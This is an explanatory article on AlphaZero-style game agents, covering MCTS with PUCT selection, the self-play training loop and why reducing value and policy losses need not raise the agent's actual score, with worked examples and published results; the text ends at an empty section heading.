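# Training losses and actual scores in AlphaZero-style search agents

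## How an AlphaZero-style agent plays, learns and is scored

AlphaZero is a game-playing program that DeepMind introduced in 2017. Starting with only the rules, it plays millions of games against itself and becomes stronger than the best human players in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Its two main parts are a neural network and a tree search. Given a position, the network estimates the game's result and assigns a probability to each possible move. The search uses these outputs to look ahead before every move. Researchers have since applied the design to video games, puzzles and route planning, and programs that follow it are AlphaZero-style agents.

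An AlphaZero-style agent is meant to score well, for example by winning a game, solving a puzzle or finding a short route. Its network is trained to reduce a loss rather than to raise the score directly. The loss falls as the network predicts results more accurately and copies the search's moves more closely. Designers expect the score to rise as the loss falls. This expectation has held up very well in board games, although the definitions of loss and score do not guarantee it.

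### States, rewards and the score

Martin and Sandholm (2024), in *AlphaZeroES*, define the basic terms in a way that suits single-agent problems as well as games. A state s is the situation in front of the agent, such as a chess position or a map of cities with a mark on those already visited. An action a is a move available in that state. After each action the environment, meaning the game or problem outside the agent, returns a reward r, which is a number, and a new state. A policy π gives every action in every state a probability. One run from the first state to the last is an episode, and the return from step t onwards is

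R_t = r_t + γ_t R_{t+1}

where the discount factor γ_t sets how much later rewards count and drops to zero when the episode ends. The score is R_0, the return from the very first step. In chess every reward is zero until the game is over, when the agent receives +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss, so the score is simply the result. In Martin and Sandholm's version of the travelling salesman problem, the agent picks the order in which to visit 20 randomly placed cities, and the score is minus the length of the tour.

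Scores vary between episodes, because the starting state may be random and the agent may pick some moves at random. The quantity to maximise is therefore the expected score,

J(θ) = E[R_0]

where θ stands for the parameters of the network (its adjustable weights) and E for the average over episodes that the whole agent plays, search included.

In a two-player game, J also depends on the opponent. An agent that plays against itself averages zero however strong it is, because one side's win is the other's loss. Researchers therefore test the agent against other programs and report its strength in Elo. Elo ratings are fitted to match results so that the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* uses a scale on which a 200-point lead corresponds to a 75% chance of winning.

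The ratings in that work also show how much of the score comes from the search. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor for Go alone, reached a rating of 5,185. The same network without search, always playing the move with the highest probability, reached 3,055, a little below the early version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015. Search therefore added more than 2,000 points, and J is a property of the whole agent, which includes both the network and the search.

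### How the search picks a move

The search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of future positions one simulation at a time. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) describes how earlier game programs tried all moves and looked ahead as far as they could. MCTS instead samples, deliberately leaving some moves out.

The root of the tree is the current position, and each edge is a move a from some position s. Every edge stores three numbers. The visit count N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have passed through the edge, the action value Q(s,a) is the average of their evaluations, and the prior P(s,a) is the network's probability for the move. The simulation budget is the number of simulations the agent runs before each move. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 in training. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert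 and colleagues, 2017) reports 800 for AlphaZero's training. Martin and Sandholm's standard setting uses only 8.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a simulation into selection, expansion, evaluation and backup. During selection the search walks down the tree from the root. At each position it follows the move with the highest value of Q(s,a) + U(s,a), where

U(s,a) = c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

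This is the PUCT rule. Q is the average result of the move's simulations so far, and U is a bonus that favours moves the search has rarely tried. The bonus is proportional to the network's prior, so the prior determines which moves the search tries first. The sum under the square root runs over all moves b from the position, so a neglected move's bonus grows while simulations go to other moves. The denominator reduces the bonus each time the search tries the move. The constant c sets the weight of exploration relative to Q. As visits accumulate, the choice depends less on the prior and more on Q.

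Implementations differ in the details. MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero that learns its own model of the rules, replaces c with an expression that grows slowly with the number of visits. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) gives constants for which this expression starts at 1.25 and rises by only 0.04 after 800 visits. MuZero also rescales Q to the range from 0 to 1, because a large Q could otherwise outweigh the bonus in tasks without fixed limits on the score.

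Selection stops at a position that is not yet in the tree, and expansion adds it as a new node. The network evaluates the position once and returns a value v and move probabilities p. The probabilities become the priors on the new edges, whose visit counts and action values Q start at zero. During backup, the search carries v back along the path to the root, adding one to each visit count and updating each Q to the new average. If the task gives rewards before the end, the search also adds those it met along the path. In a two-player game, v changes sign at each level because a position that is good for one player is bad for the other.

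The averaging matters because the network's evaluations contain errors. Silver and colleagues argue in the AlphaZero preprint that these errors tend to cancel when MCTS averages over a large subtree, while the minimax search of traditional chess programs passes the largest errors up to the root.

For example, suppose the agent in a small single-player puzzle has three moves, A, B and C, with priors 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The constant c is 1, scores lie between −1 and 1, and the only reward comes at the end. Before the first simulation, all three PUCT values are zero, so the search breaks the tie by choosing A, the move with the highest prior.

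| Simulation | Q + U for A | Q + U for B | Q + U for C | Path | Network value v | Updated edge at the root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | −0.2 | A: N = 1, Q = −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | B | 0.6 | B: N = 1, Q = 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.14 | B, then B1 | 0.4 | B: N = 2, Q = 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.17 | B, then B1, then one move further | 0.6 | B: N = 3, Q = 0.53 |

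The first simulation tries A, the move with the highest prior, and reaches a poor position. That lowers A's total to −0.2 + 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.10, so the second simulation tries B and reaches a good position. From the third simulation on, the search passes through B and applies the same rule one level down, to the moves B1 and B2, which have priors 0.6 and 0.4. In the fourth simulation, B1's total is 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.70 and B2's is 0.40, so the search continues deeper through B1.

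After four simulations, moves A, B and C have visit counts of 1, 3 and 0, or shares of 0.25, 0.75 and 0. The network had given them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the search has reversed the order of A and B. Move C has a share of zero only because no simulation reached it, which is one reason visit counts are a flawed training target.

To choose a move, the agent raises each move's visit count to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and picks each move with probability proportional to the result. The agent in the example plays B 75% of the time at τ = 1 and 90% of the time at τ = 0.5. As τ approaches zero, the probability that it plays the most visited move approaches 100%. AlphaGo Zero used τ = 1 for the first 30 moves of each training game, for variety, and a temperature near zero for later moves and in evaluation matches. During training it also mixed random noise into the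 priors at the root, with a quarter of the weight, so that any move could get a visit.

Schrittwieser and colleagues note that this kind of search converges to optimal play with unlimited simulations. The quality of the network would then make no difference to the final choice. It matters a great deal at 800 simulations, and even more at 8, because the network determines which small part of the tree the search explores.

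### The training loop

Training begins with random parameters, so play in the first games is close to random. The agent plays whole games against itself, or whole episodes in a single-agent task, and runs a search at every position. For each position it stores the state s, the visit distribution w from the search, and the result R, which it fills in once the game is over. In a two-player game, R is the result from the viewpoint of the player to move.

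An optimiser then draws batches of stored triples and adjusts θ by gradient descent, that is, by small steps in the direction that most reduces a loss. In Martin and Sandholm's notation the planning loss is

L(θ) = Σ_t (R_t − v_t)² + Σ_t H(w_t, p_t)

where v_t and p_t are the network's outputs for the state s_t. The first sum is the value loss, the squared difference between predicted and actual result. The second is the policy loss. H is the cross-entropy, H(w, p) = −Σ_a w(a) log p(a), which for a given w is smallest when p equals w. Silver and colleagues write z for the result and π for the visit distribution, and they add a small penalty on the size of the parameters to prevent overfitting. In tasks with long episodes the value target is often an n-step return, which takes the actual rewards of the next n steps and an estimate for everything after them. MuZero trains this way on Atari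 video games, and so does the AlphaZero framework in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025).

In the puzzle above, suppose the network valued the root at 0.1 and the agent went on to solve the puzzle, scoring 1. The value loss at the root is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The policy loss is −(0.25 log 0.6 + 0.75 log 0.3), or about 1.03. A gradient step raises v, raises the probability of B and lowers those of A and C. The policy loss would still be 0.56 if the network matched the visit distribution w exactly, because cross-entropy cannot fall below the entropy of w. When the agent next reaches this position, the search starts with more weight on B and can spend its simulations on B's continuations.

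Silver and colleagues describe the loop as a version of policy iteration, a classical method that alternates between estimating how well the current policy does from each state (policy evaluation) and using those estimates to build a better policy (policy improvement). In AlphaGo Zero, the search improves the policy, since its visit distribution usually picks much stronger moves than the network's raw probabilities. Self-play evaluates the improved policy, since the game results show how well the search-guided moves do. The network is then trained to predict both the visit distribution and the game results. In the textbook case, with an exact table of values for every state, no round of policy iteration can make the policy worse, but this guarantee doesn't extend to a network that fits its targets only approximately.

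Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) call this loop expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. The search is a slow, strong expert, and the network is a faster apprentice that learns to imitate it. The improved apprentice then guides the search, which produces a better expert to imitate. According to the paper, the speed of learning depends on how far the expert is ahead of the apprentice and how much of that gap the next apprentice closes.

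Their experiments on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges, tested one iteration of the loop in isolation. They first trained a network to imitate plain MCTS with 10,000 simulations per move. Playing without search, the network won 87 of 162 games against plain MCTS. When they then used the network to guide the search, the combination won 97% of its games against plain MCTS. Calls to the network halved the speed of the search, but this was a small disadvantage, since plain MCTS with twice as many simulations won only 56% of games against the original version.

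### The planning loss beside the expected score

| | Planning loss L(θ) | Expected score J(θ) |
|---|---|---|
| Object measured | the network's outputs, position by position | the play of the whole agent, search included |
| Standard of comparison | visit distributions and results from recent games | the rewards of the task |
| Yield of one game | a result and a move distribution for every position | one number |
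| Gradient | available by ordinary backpropagation | not available through standard search |
| Aim | lower | higher |

Agents are trained on L even though the goal is J, partly for a mathematical reason. Gradient descent requires that a small change in the parameters produce a small, measurable change in the objective, and Martin and Sandholm point out that standard MCTS is not differentiable. The search picks the highest PUCT value at every step. A tiny change in θ usually leaves all those picks the same, but occasionally it changes one and sends the simulation down a different branch. The visit counts therefore stay flat and then jump, so their derivative carries no useful information. Ordinary policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of actions that led to good scores, need this derivative. Some optimisers, such as evolution strategies, do not. *AlphaZeroES* (Martin and Sandholm,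 2025), the conference version of their work, uses an evolution strategy to train on the score directly.

A 200-move game of Go yields a single win or loss, which doesn't show which moves led to it. The game also yields 200 training triples, each with a target probability for every one of the 362 possible moves. The 200 value targets add less information than their number suggests, because they all repeat the same result with a positive or negative sign. The new information at each position comes from the search, which has compared the moves available there.

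Measuring J is also slow because it takes many games. AlphaGo Zero tested it directly during training. Every 1,000 training steps, the new network, using search, played 400 games against the best network so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55%. For two equally strong networks, the standard error of the win rate over 400 games is 2.5 percentage points, so the threshold was two standard errors above an even score. AlphaZero dropped this test and always generates its games with the latest network, so no step of its training loop checks whether a lower loss has produced a stronger player.

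The loop is meant to raise J through repeated policy improvement, and it has done so to a superhuman level in Go, chess and shogi. In March 2016, in a match that Plaat describes, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human Go players, by 4 games to 1. After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat that version of AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report the final AlphaZero results in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, a world-champion program, and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero. In chess, it searched about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. Repeated training runs reached similar strength.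 MuZero later matched this level without access to the rules.

These results show that the loop can raise J when the network is large, each move gets hundreds of simulations and the agent plays millions of games, but not that every reduction of L raises J. One complication is that the training targets, which are the agent's own visit distributions and game results, change as it improves. L can therefore stay level while play gets much better, and losses from two training stages do not measure performance on the same task.

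The choice of training targets matters too. Silver and colleagues trained a second copy of AlphaGo Zero's network on human games. The loss had the same form, but the target was the human player's move instead of the visit distribution. This copy predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the self-taught network (54.3% compared with 49.0%), but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training.

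L can even be nearly perfect while J is as bad as possible. This can happen in a puzzle with no negative scores if, at every position, the network puts almost all its probability on one useless move and predicts a score of zero. With a small simulation budget and no noise at the root, every simulation follows the useless move, so the visit distribution matches the network's probabilities and the policy loss is close to zero. The episode then ends with a score of zero, as predicted, so the value loss is also zero. Root noise and varied play make this outcome less likely in practice, but they are additions to the loop and do not appear in the formula for L. A lower L therefore implies a higher J only under further conditions.

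## The value loss: when a smaller prediction error does not give better moves

The value loss falls when the network's predictions get closer to the results the agent obtains. But to choose a move, the agent must identify the best one available, and predictions can become more accurate while putting the moves in a worse order.

Suppose an agent can play move A or move B, with true values of 0.6 and 0.5. The true value of a move is the expected score if the agent plays perfectly afterwards. Two networks each estimate both values, and the agent picks the move with the higher estimate.

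| | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Mean squared error | Move played | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.09 | A | 0 |
| Second network | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.0036 | B | 0.1 |

The second network's error is 25 times smaller, but it leads the agent to play B and give up 0.1 of expected score. The first network underrates both moves by the same amount, so its error cancels when the agent compares them.

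The final choice of move depends mainly on the order of the values, but a value network for MCTS also needs the differences between them to be roughly the right size. AlphaZero's PUCT rule adds Q to an exploration bonus, so if a network halves every difference between moves, the bonus has twice as much relative weight even though the order stays the same. Untried moves start with Q = 0, so an error that lowers every value makes tried moves look worse than untried ones and spreads the simulations more widely.

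The same problem occurs in automated planning, where a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. The program uses a heuristic to estimate each state's distance from the goal. Greedy best-first search always continues from the state with the lowest estimate, so only the order of the estimates affects it. According to *Learning to Rank for Synthesizing Planning Heuristics* (2016), how accurately a heuristic orders states is a better indicator of a greedy planner's performance than the heuristic's mean squared error. On problems from the International Planning Competition, heuristics trained to rank states beat those trained by ordinary regression.

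Chrestien, Edelkamp and colleagues (2023) prove in *Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal* that a best-first search follows one optimal path without a detour exactly when the next state on that path always ranks ahead of every other state in the queue. The usual regression loss covers only states on the solution paths in the training data, so it can be zero while states off those paths have even lower estimates. The search can then be arbitrarily slow. Chrestien and colleagues replace this loss with one that penalises each pair of states in the wrong order, which did better in all eight test domains. The method doesn't transfer directly to AlphaZero, because MCTS averages evaluations and an average of ranks doesn't correspond to a score.

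### How much score a value error can cost

A small enough value error does limit the damage. Singh and Yee, in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, consider a greedy agent, which looks one move ahead and picks the move with the highest sum of reward and discounted estimated value. Suppose the estimate is within ε of the optimal value in every state. The agent's expected return then falls short of the optimum by at most

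2γε / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. To see why, suppose that a is the best move and the agent picks b. In the worst case the network rates the state after a too low by ε and the state after b too high by ε. Move b can then look as good as a although it is worth 2γε less. The factor γ appears because both estimates concern the next state. The agent may make an equally costly mistake at every later step, and the discounted sum 2γε(1 + γ + γ² + …) gives the bound.

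Usually ε is unknown, because measuring it requires the optimal values. The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* give a version of the bound that needs only the network's own estimates. Let δ be the largest change that one exact step of lookahead would make to any estimate. Then ε is at most δ/(1 − γ), and the loss is at most 2γδ/(1 − γ)².

Both bounds are usually far too high. With ε = 0.06 and γ = 0.99, the first bound allows a loss of 11.9, although scores between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 2. With γ = 1, which is standard in board games, the first bound is infinite. In the two-move example, where only one decision counts, the same argument gives a regret bound of 2ε. This bound is 0.6 for the first network, whose actual regret is 0, and 0.12 for the second, whose actual regret is 0.1.

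The bound is loose partly because it assumes the largest possible error at every step, with opposite signs on the two moves that matter. Farahmand's *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* gives another reason, based on the action gap, which is the difference in true value between the best move and the alternative. If the error on each move is less than half the gap, the agent picks the best move, and further gains in accuracy don't change its choice. If the gap is tiny, the agent may pick the wrong move but loses very little. In the example the gap is 0.1, so any network with errors below 0.05 on both moves picks A. Reducing the error from 0.3 to 0.06 can therefore make the move worse, while reducing it further to 0.04 guarantees that the agent picks A.

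Farahmand proves a formal version of this for problems with two actions per state. If the share of states whose gap lies between 0 and t is at most c·t^ζ, the loss of the greedy agent is at most proportional to ε^(1+ζ). A larger ζ means fewer close decisions, and the loss then shrinks faster than the error. In a 500-state chain example with γ = 0.95, the value error after k rounds of value iteration fell roughly as γ^k and the loss roughly as γ^(1.85k). At those rates, 50 rounds reduce the error to about 8% of its initial size and the loss to about 1%.

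These results justify training on value error in general, but they concern the largest error in any state (Farahmand also has a version for averages). The value loss is an average over recorded positions, so it can be low even when the errors at a few decisive positions are large. A small loss in discounted return can also correspond to a serious failure. In Singh and Yee's example, the only aim is to reach a goal, and with heavy discounting an agent that never reaches it may have a return only slightly below the optimum.

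### Why search selects overestimates

Errors can do more harm in a search than their average size suggests, because the search goes to the positions with the highest estimates, and those include a disproportionate number of overestimates. The statistical fact behind this is that the expected maximum of several noisy estimates is at least as large as the maximum of their expected values:

E[max_a X_a] ≥ max_a E[X_a]

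*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent that can either stop at once for a reward of 0 or move to a state B with many actions. Each action in B gives a random reward with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1, so stopping is better. But if there are ten actions and the agent tries each once, the highest of the ten rewards averages about 1.44, which makes B look much better than stopping.

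*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) proves that errors from any source, not just random rewards, can make the maximum too high, even when they average zero over the actions. For example, suppose two moves have equal true value and their estimates have a mean squared error of 0.0036. If the errors sum to zero, one estimate is 0.06 too high and the other 0.06 too low, so the maximum is always 0.06 too high. The paper also fits smooth functions to noise-free samples of the true values. Between the sample points, the fitted functions differ, and their maximum is often above the true value.

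In AlphaZero's search, when the network overrates a position, the Q of the move leading to it rises, and PUCT gives that move more simulations. If the network evaluates the deeper positions correctly, their values lower Q again, and the error only wastes some simulations. A budget of 8 simulations may be too small for this correction. If the network overrates the whole line of play, extra simulations only repeat the error.

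Averaging also introduces an error in the opposite direction. The average for a position includes the poor moves tried during exploration, so it tends to be lower than the value of the best continuation. In the plain MCTS tests in *Measurable Monte Carlo Search Error Bounds* (2021), the search did not overestimate the true value at any sample count. After the search ends, a common remedy is to replace the average with the value of the best move found. This removes the downward bias but again takes a maximum over noisy estimates. The search can also underestimate a position as a whole and still choose the move whose estimation errors most favor it.

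### Training results come from a noisier player

AlphaZero's value network is trained on the results of training games, which the agent plays with random moves and search noise that it doesn't use in matches. A squared loss is lowest when the prediction equals the average of the targets, so even a network with the lowest possible loss predicts the average result of this noisier play, not the result of perfect play or of the agent's own best play.

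Suppose a line of play wins if the agent finds the only good move ten times in a row, and loses otherwise. In a match the agent finds all ten, so the line is worth 1. In training some of its moves are random, so it plays the right move 90% of the time and completes the line only 35% of the time. With a loss counted as −1, the average result is −0.30. A network that predicts −0.30 has minimised its loss, but a search that uses this prediction will choose a drawn position worth 0 over the winning line. In self-play the opponent also makes random moves, which raises the average, but the two effects cancel only if both sides have equally little room for error.

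In *Value targets in off-policy AlphaZero*, Willemsen, Baier and Kaisers propose a target that leaves out this exploration. After each search, their method starts at the root and follows the most visited move at every level until it reaches a leaf. The network's value for that leaf becomes the target for the root position. They call the agent AlphaZero with greedy backups (A0GB) and compare it with the original and two intermediate designs.

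| Target | Value used for training | Exploration in the target |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | result of the training game | all random moves in the rest of the game |
| Soft-Z | average value of the root after the search | exploratory moves in the search |
| A0C | average value of the best move at the root | exploratory moves below the first level |
| A0GB | value of the leaf at the end of the most visited line | none |

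*A0C* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2018) introduced the third target for tasks with continuous actions, such as swinging up a pendulum. The target was meant to have less random variation than game results, and it used the best root value because exploration makes up a substantial part of a small search.

Willemsen and colleagues first tested the four targets in a corridor where the agent can move right, up or down. Reaching the far end gives a reward of 0.1. Leaving the corridor ends the episode, with a reward of 0 on one side and −1 on the other. The best policy is always to move right, but if the chance of ending at −1 is above one in eleven, trying for the far end is worth less than leaving for 0. Over eight moves, a 1.2% chance at each move is enough to exceed that threshold. They stored values in a table instead of a network to rule out approximation errors. After 40,000 games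 with 100 simulations per move, only the agent with greedy backups preferred to move right in every state. It had visited state 7, deep in the corridor, 540 times, compared with 106 for A0C, 43 for soft-Z and 14 for the original target.

The results in board games were less clear-cut. Willemsen and colleagues used Connect Four, where players drop discs to make a line of four, and a 6×6 version of Breakthrough, a race to get a piece across the board. Agents trained on any of the three alternative targets learned faster and ended up stronger than those trained on the original, but the alternatives differed only marginally from one another. If exploration in the target were the main problem, A0GB should have clearly beaten the other two. Lower variance may explain much of the improvement, since the original target depends on a single game and so varies the most with chance. A0GB was less sensitive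 than the original to the temperature used in training, as one would expect if it removes the effect of random moves. It may still suffer from the selection of overestimates, since it too follows the moves that the search ranks highest, but Willemsen and colleagues leave this question open.

### Perfect play with wrong values

An agent can also play perfectly while its network's value predictions are badly wrong. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, a game small enough to check every legal position. The agent quickly learned to play optimally against a perfect opponent. Yet the network misjudged many positions, sometimes predicting a loss with high confidence in a won position. The largest errors were in positions the agent had rarely or never seen in training.

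In many of these positions, the network's policy head put its probability on a winning move while its value head predicted a loss. Grupen and colleagues call this policy-value misalignment. They trace it to the planning loss, which has one term for each of these outputs but none that penalizes disagreement between them. The search can hide the fault. If the prior leads it to the winning move, a few simulations reach the end of the game, where the result comes from the rules instead of the value head.

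The measure of misalignment is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Here it compares the search's visit distribution with one computed from the value head alone, which gives each move a probability proportional to e^v, where v is the predicted value of the position it leads to. This second distribution is rather flat. With one winning move, eight losing moves and perfect values, it gives the winning move a probability of only 48%, so a search that puts all its visits on that move still has a divergence of 0.73. Comparing the divergences of two training methods is therefore more informative than looking at either one alone.

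Their remedy, VISA-VIS, changes two parts of training:

- Value-informed selection (VIS) alternates at random between picking moves from the search and picking them from the value-based distribution. Errors in the value head then affect the games from which the network learns.
- Value-informed symmetric augmentation (VISA) rotates, mirrors or colour-reverses each position and adds to the training data the version whose predicted value differs most from that of the original.

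In tic-tac-toe, VISA-VIS halved misalignment, and its squared value error exceeded 3 in 0.6% of positions, about a seventh of AlphaZero's share. For larger games, Grupen and colleagues looked for difficult endgames by making a trained AlphaZero play the move it favoured least at every turn, and kept the positions where AlphaZero's squared value error exceeded 1.

| Game and positions | Measure | AlphaZero | VISA-VIS |
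|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | average value generalisation error | 1.44 | 0.64 |
| 4×4 tic-tac-toe, 10,241 endgames | average value error | 2.63 | 1.20 |
| 4×4 tic-tac-toe, same endgames | misalignment | 1.41 | 0.33 |
| Connect Four, 52,768 endgames | average value error | 2.36 | 1.29 |
| Connect Four, same endgames | misalignment | 0.98 | 0.43 |

The comparison somewhat favours VISA-VIS, because AlphaZero's errors determined which endgames were included. This matters less in 4×4 tic-tac-toe, because three separately trained AlphaZero models all failed on the chosen positions.

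Accurate values do not ensure that the policy and value heads agree. Another AlphaZero agent in the tic-tac-toe study started its training games from random positions, so its training covered the whole game. It made almost no large value errors, but its heads were more misaligned than the ordinary agent's.

The more accurate value predictions barely affected the score under normal play because AlphaZero already played optimally, although VISA-VIS reached that level sooner in Connect Four. Grupen and colleagues suspect that the hidden errors matter against unusual opponents. They think these errors may also explain why amateurs' tactics can beat strong Go programs, but their experiments don't test that explanation.

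### More accurate values inside the same search

Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, measure value accuracy and quality of play separately, in games where a solver knows the truth. They compare AlphaZero with approximate value iteration (AVI), a much simpler method that uses no tree search in training. AVI's target for a position is the best value it can reach in one move,

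y(s) = max_a [R(s,a) − γV(s′)]

where R is the reward, s′ is the position after move a, and the minus sign turns the opponent's value into the player's. Training then minimises the squared difference between V(s) and y(s). In the main experiments AVI plays against itself with the highest-rated move 70% of the time and a random move otherwise. Like the greedy backup, its target assumes the best move even when the agent goes on to play a random one.

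The main comparison uses Connect Four and Hex on a 7×7 board. AVI and AlphaZero had the same network design apart from the policy head, the same number of training positions and the same 2.4 million gradient updates. AlphaZero trained with budgets from 32 to 512 simulations per move. Boige and colleagues evaluated every agent in three ways:

- Value error is the average absolute difference between the network's value and the solver's value on a fixed set of positions.
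- Regret is the average value lost by one move of the agent in those positions.
- Error rate is the share of full games against the solver in which the agent does worse than the opening allows, for example by drawing a won game.

They separate the first two because a value function that is wrong by the same amount everywhere can still give perfect greedy play, as in the two-move example.

AVI had the lower value error in both games, and its lead grew during training. More simulations reduced AlphaZero's error, but even with 512 it remained higher than AVI's. Part of this gap comes from the training targets, because the error is measured against a solver whose values assume perfect play by both sides. AVI's target approximates those values directly, while AlphaZero's network learns to predict the results of noisy games. AlphaZero can therefore have a low value loss on its own targets even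 when its values are far from the solver's.

More accurate values did not always mean more wins. The table gives average scores per game. Greedy AVI looks one move ahead, so it needs at most 7 network evaluations per move in Connect Four and 49 in Hex.

| Game | AVI's value error | Greedy AVI's score against AlphaZero with 512 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | lower | −0.09 ± 0.04 |
| Hex, 7×7 | lower | +0.38 ± 0.09 |

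In Connect Four, the agent with the more accurate values lost slightly more games than it won. The agents also differ in how far they look ahead, which could explain the result, so it isn't evidence that accuracy hurts play. Experiments on artificial game trees are consistent with this explanation. AVI had the lower value error on every type of tree, but its advantage in play was smaller on deep, narrow trees, where MCTS can search beyond a wrongly evaluated position.

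With everything else equal, more accurate values did produce better moves. To separate the value function from the search, Boige and colleagues ran two versions of AlphaZero's MCTS with the same prior and simulation budget, one using AlphaZero's values at the leaves and the other using AVI's. The version with AVI's values made fewer errors against the solver at every budget, in both Connect Four and Hex. AVI's values were also much stronger in a minimax search on Connect Four that used no policy network.

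The result also held in Othello and 9×9 Go, which are too large for an exact solver. The opponent there was MiniZero, an independently trained AlphaZero agent with 200 simulations per move. Greedy AVI lost to it in both games, since a single step of lookahead cannot concentrate on promising lines. But MiniZero became stronger in both games when its search used AVI's values instead of its own, with the prior and the budget unchanged. The combination is a diagnostic test and not a practical agent, because it runs two networks at every leaf. Nobody has yet repeated the test on chess or full-size Go.

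AVI's target takes a maximum over network estimates at every position, which tends to select overestimates, so its stability is surprising. None of its 20 training runs in either Connect Four or Hex diverged. Boige and colleagues hypothesize that alternating turns may help because an overestimate for one player becomes an underestimate for the opponent one move earlier, so errors may partly cancel instead of building up. If they are right, single-agent tasks such as puzzles and route planning would not have this protection, because every step takes a maximum for the same player.

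## The policy loss: what a network copies when it imitates its search

The policy loss compares the network's move probabilities with the search's visit counts, so it is only as useful as those counts. A move collects visits partly because its simulations went well, but also because the network already gave it a high prior, because the exploration bonus favours moves with few visits, and because the agent mixes random noise into the priors during training. The network learns to reproduce the combined effect of all four.

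The prior's influence is clearest when every move has the same Q, because visits are then roughly proportional to the priors, as Wu (2020) points out in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. The network then trains on its own earlier output, plus the noise. Wu's Go program KataGo follows AlphaZero's design and gives the noise the same 25% weight. In KataGo, a move with a prior of 0.01 that happens to receive half of the noise enters the search with a prior of 0.75 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.13. If its Q equals that of the other moves, it gets about 13% of the visits, and the policy loss pulls its probability up towards 13%.

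### Visit counts as a compromise with the prior

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, found a formula for what the visit counts approximate. Let q be the list of action values that the search has found at a position, and let y be any distribution over the moves. The visit distribution approximates the y that maximises

q·y − λ KL(prior, y)

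The first term is the expected value of a move drawn from y. The second is a penalty for moving away from the prior, measured by the KL divergence. The weight of the penalty is

λ = c √N / (|A| + N)

where N is the number of simulations, |A| the number of moves and c the exploration constant in the PUCT rule. For large N, λ is close to c/√N, so halving the pull of the prior takes about four times as many simulations.

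Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, give a short derivation. Let w(a) be move a's share of the visits. Without the 1 in the denominator, the PUCT value of the move is

Q(a) + (c/√N) · prior(a) / w(a)

This is also the rate at which the objective rises as w(a) grows, so each simulation goes to the move whose share is most worth increasing. The extra visit lowers that move's PUCT value, and over time the values of all moves draw together. At the optimum they equal a common number u, which gives

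y(a) = λ · prior(a) / (u − q(a))

with u set so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose moves A and B have priors of 0.9 and 0.1 and values of 0.4 and 0.6, and λ is 0.1. Then u is 0.617 and the target is about (0.41, 0.59). A move drawn from this target is worth 0.517 on average. That beats the 0.42 of the prior but falls short of the 0.6 that B alone is worth. The values in this example are exact, so the entire shortfall comes from the penalty. With c = 1, a λ of 0.1 corresponds to about 96 simulations. Other budgets give other compromises:

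| Simulations | λ | Target probability of B | Expected value of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.444 |
| 96 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.517 |
| 800 | 0.035 | 0.84 | 0.569 |

The compromise slows learning but doesn't necessarily stop it. If the network copies the 96-simulation target exactly and the next search starts from there, B's probability rises to 0.85, and then to 0.95 a round later. This works only if the search has the right value for both moves.

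Real visit counts can also differ greatly from the formula. Grill and colleagues prove that if the optimum stays fixed during the search, each move's share of visits, calculated with one extra visit per move, differs from the optimum by at most (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N). This bound is 0.01 for two moves and 96 simulations. For the 362 moves of Go, it is 0.31 with 800 simulations and 0.98 with 8, which is barely a constraint.

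For this reason Grill and colleagues propose training on the formula instead of the counts. When the search finds a strong continuation, the formula reflects it at once, while the counts need many more simulations to do so. Counts are also coarse, since with five simulations every share is a multiple of 0.2. In a scaled-down MuZero, they tested the formula as the training target, as the rule for choosing branches during the search, and as the rule for picking the final move, both separately and together. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions, most of the gain at 5 simulations per move came from the training target. At 50 simulations the new target made no noticeable difference, and the remaining gain came from using the formula inside the search. The ablation covers only one game, but the pattern matches the bound's prediction.

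### A perfect match with the wrong move

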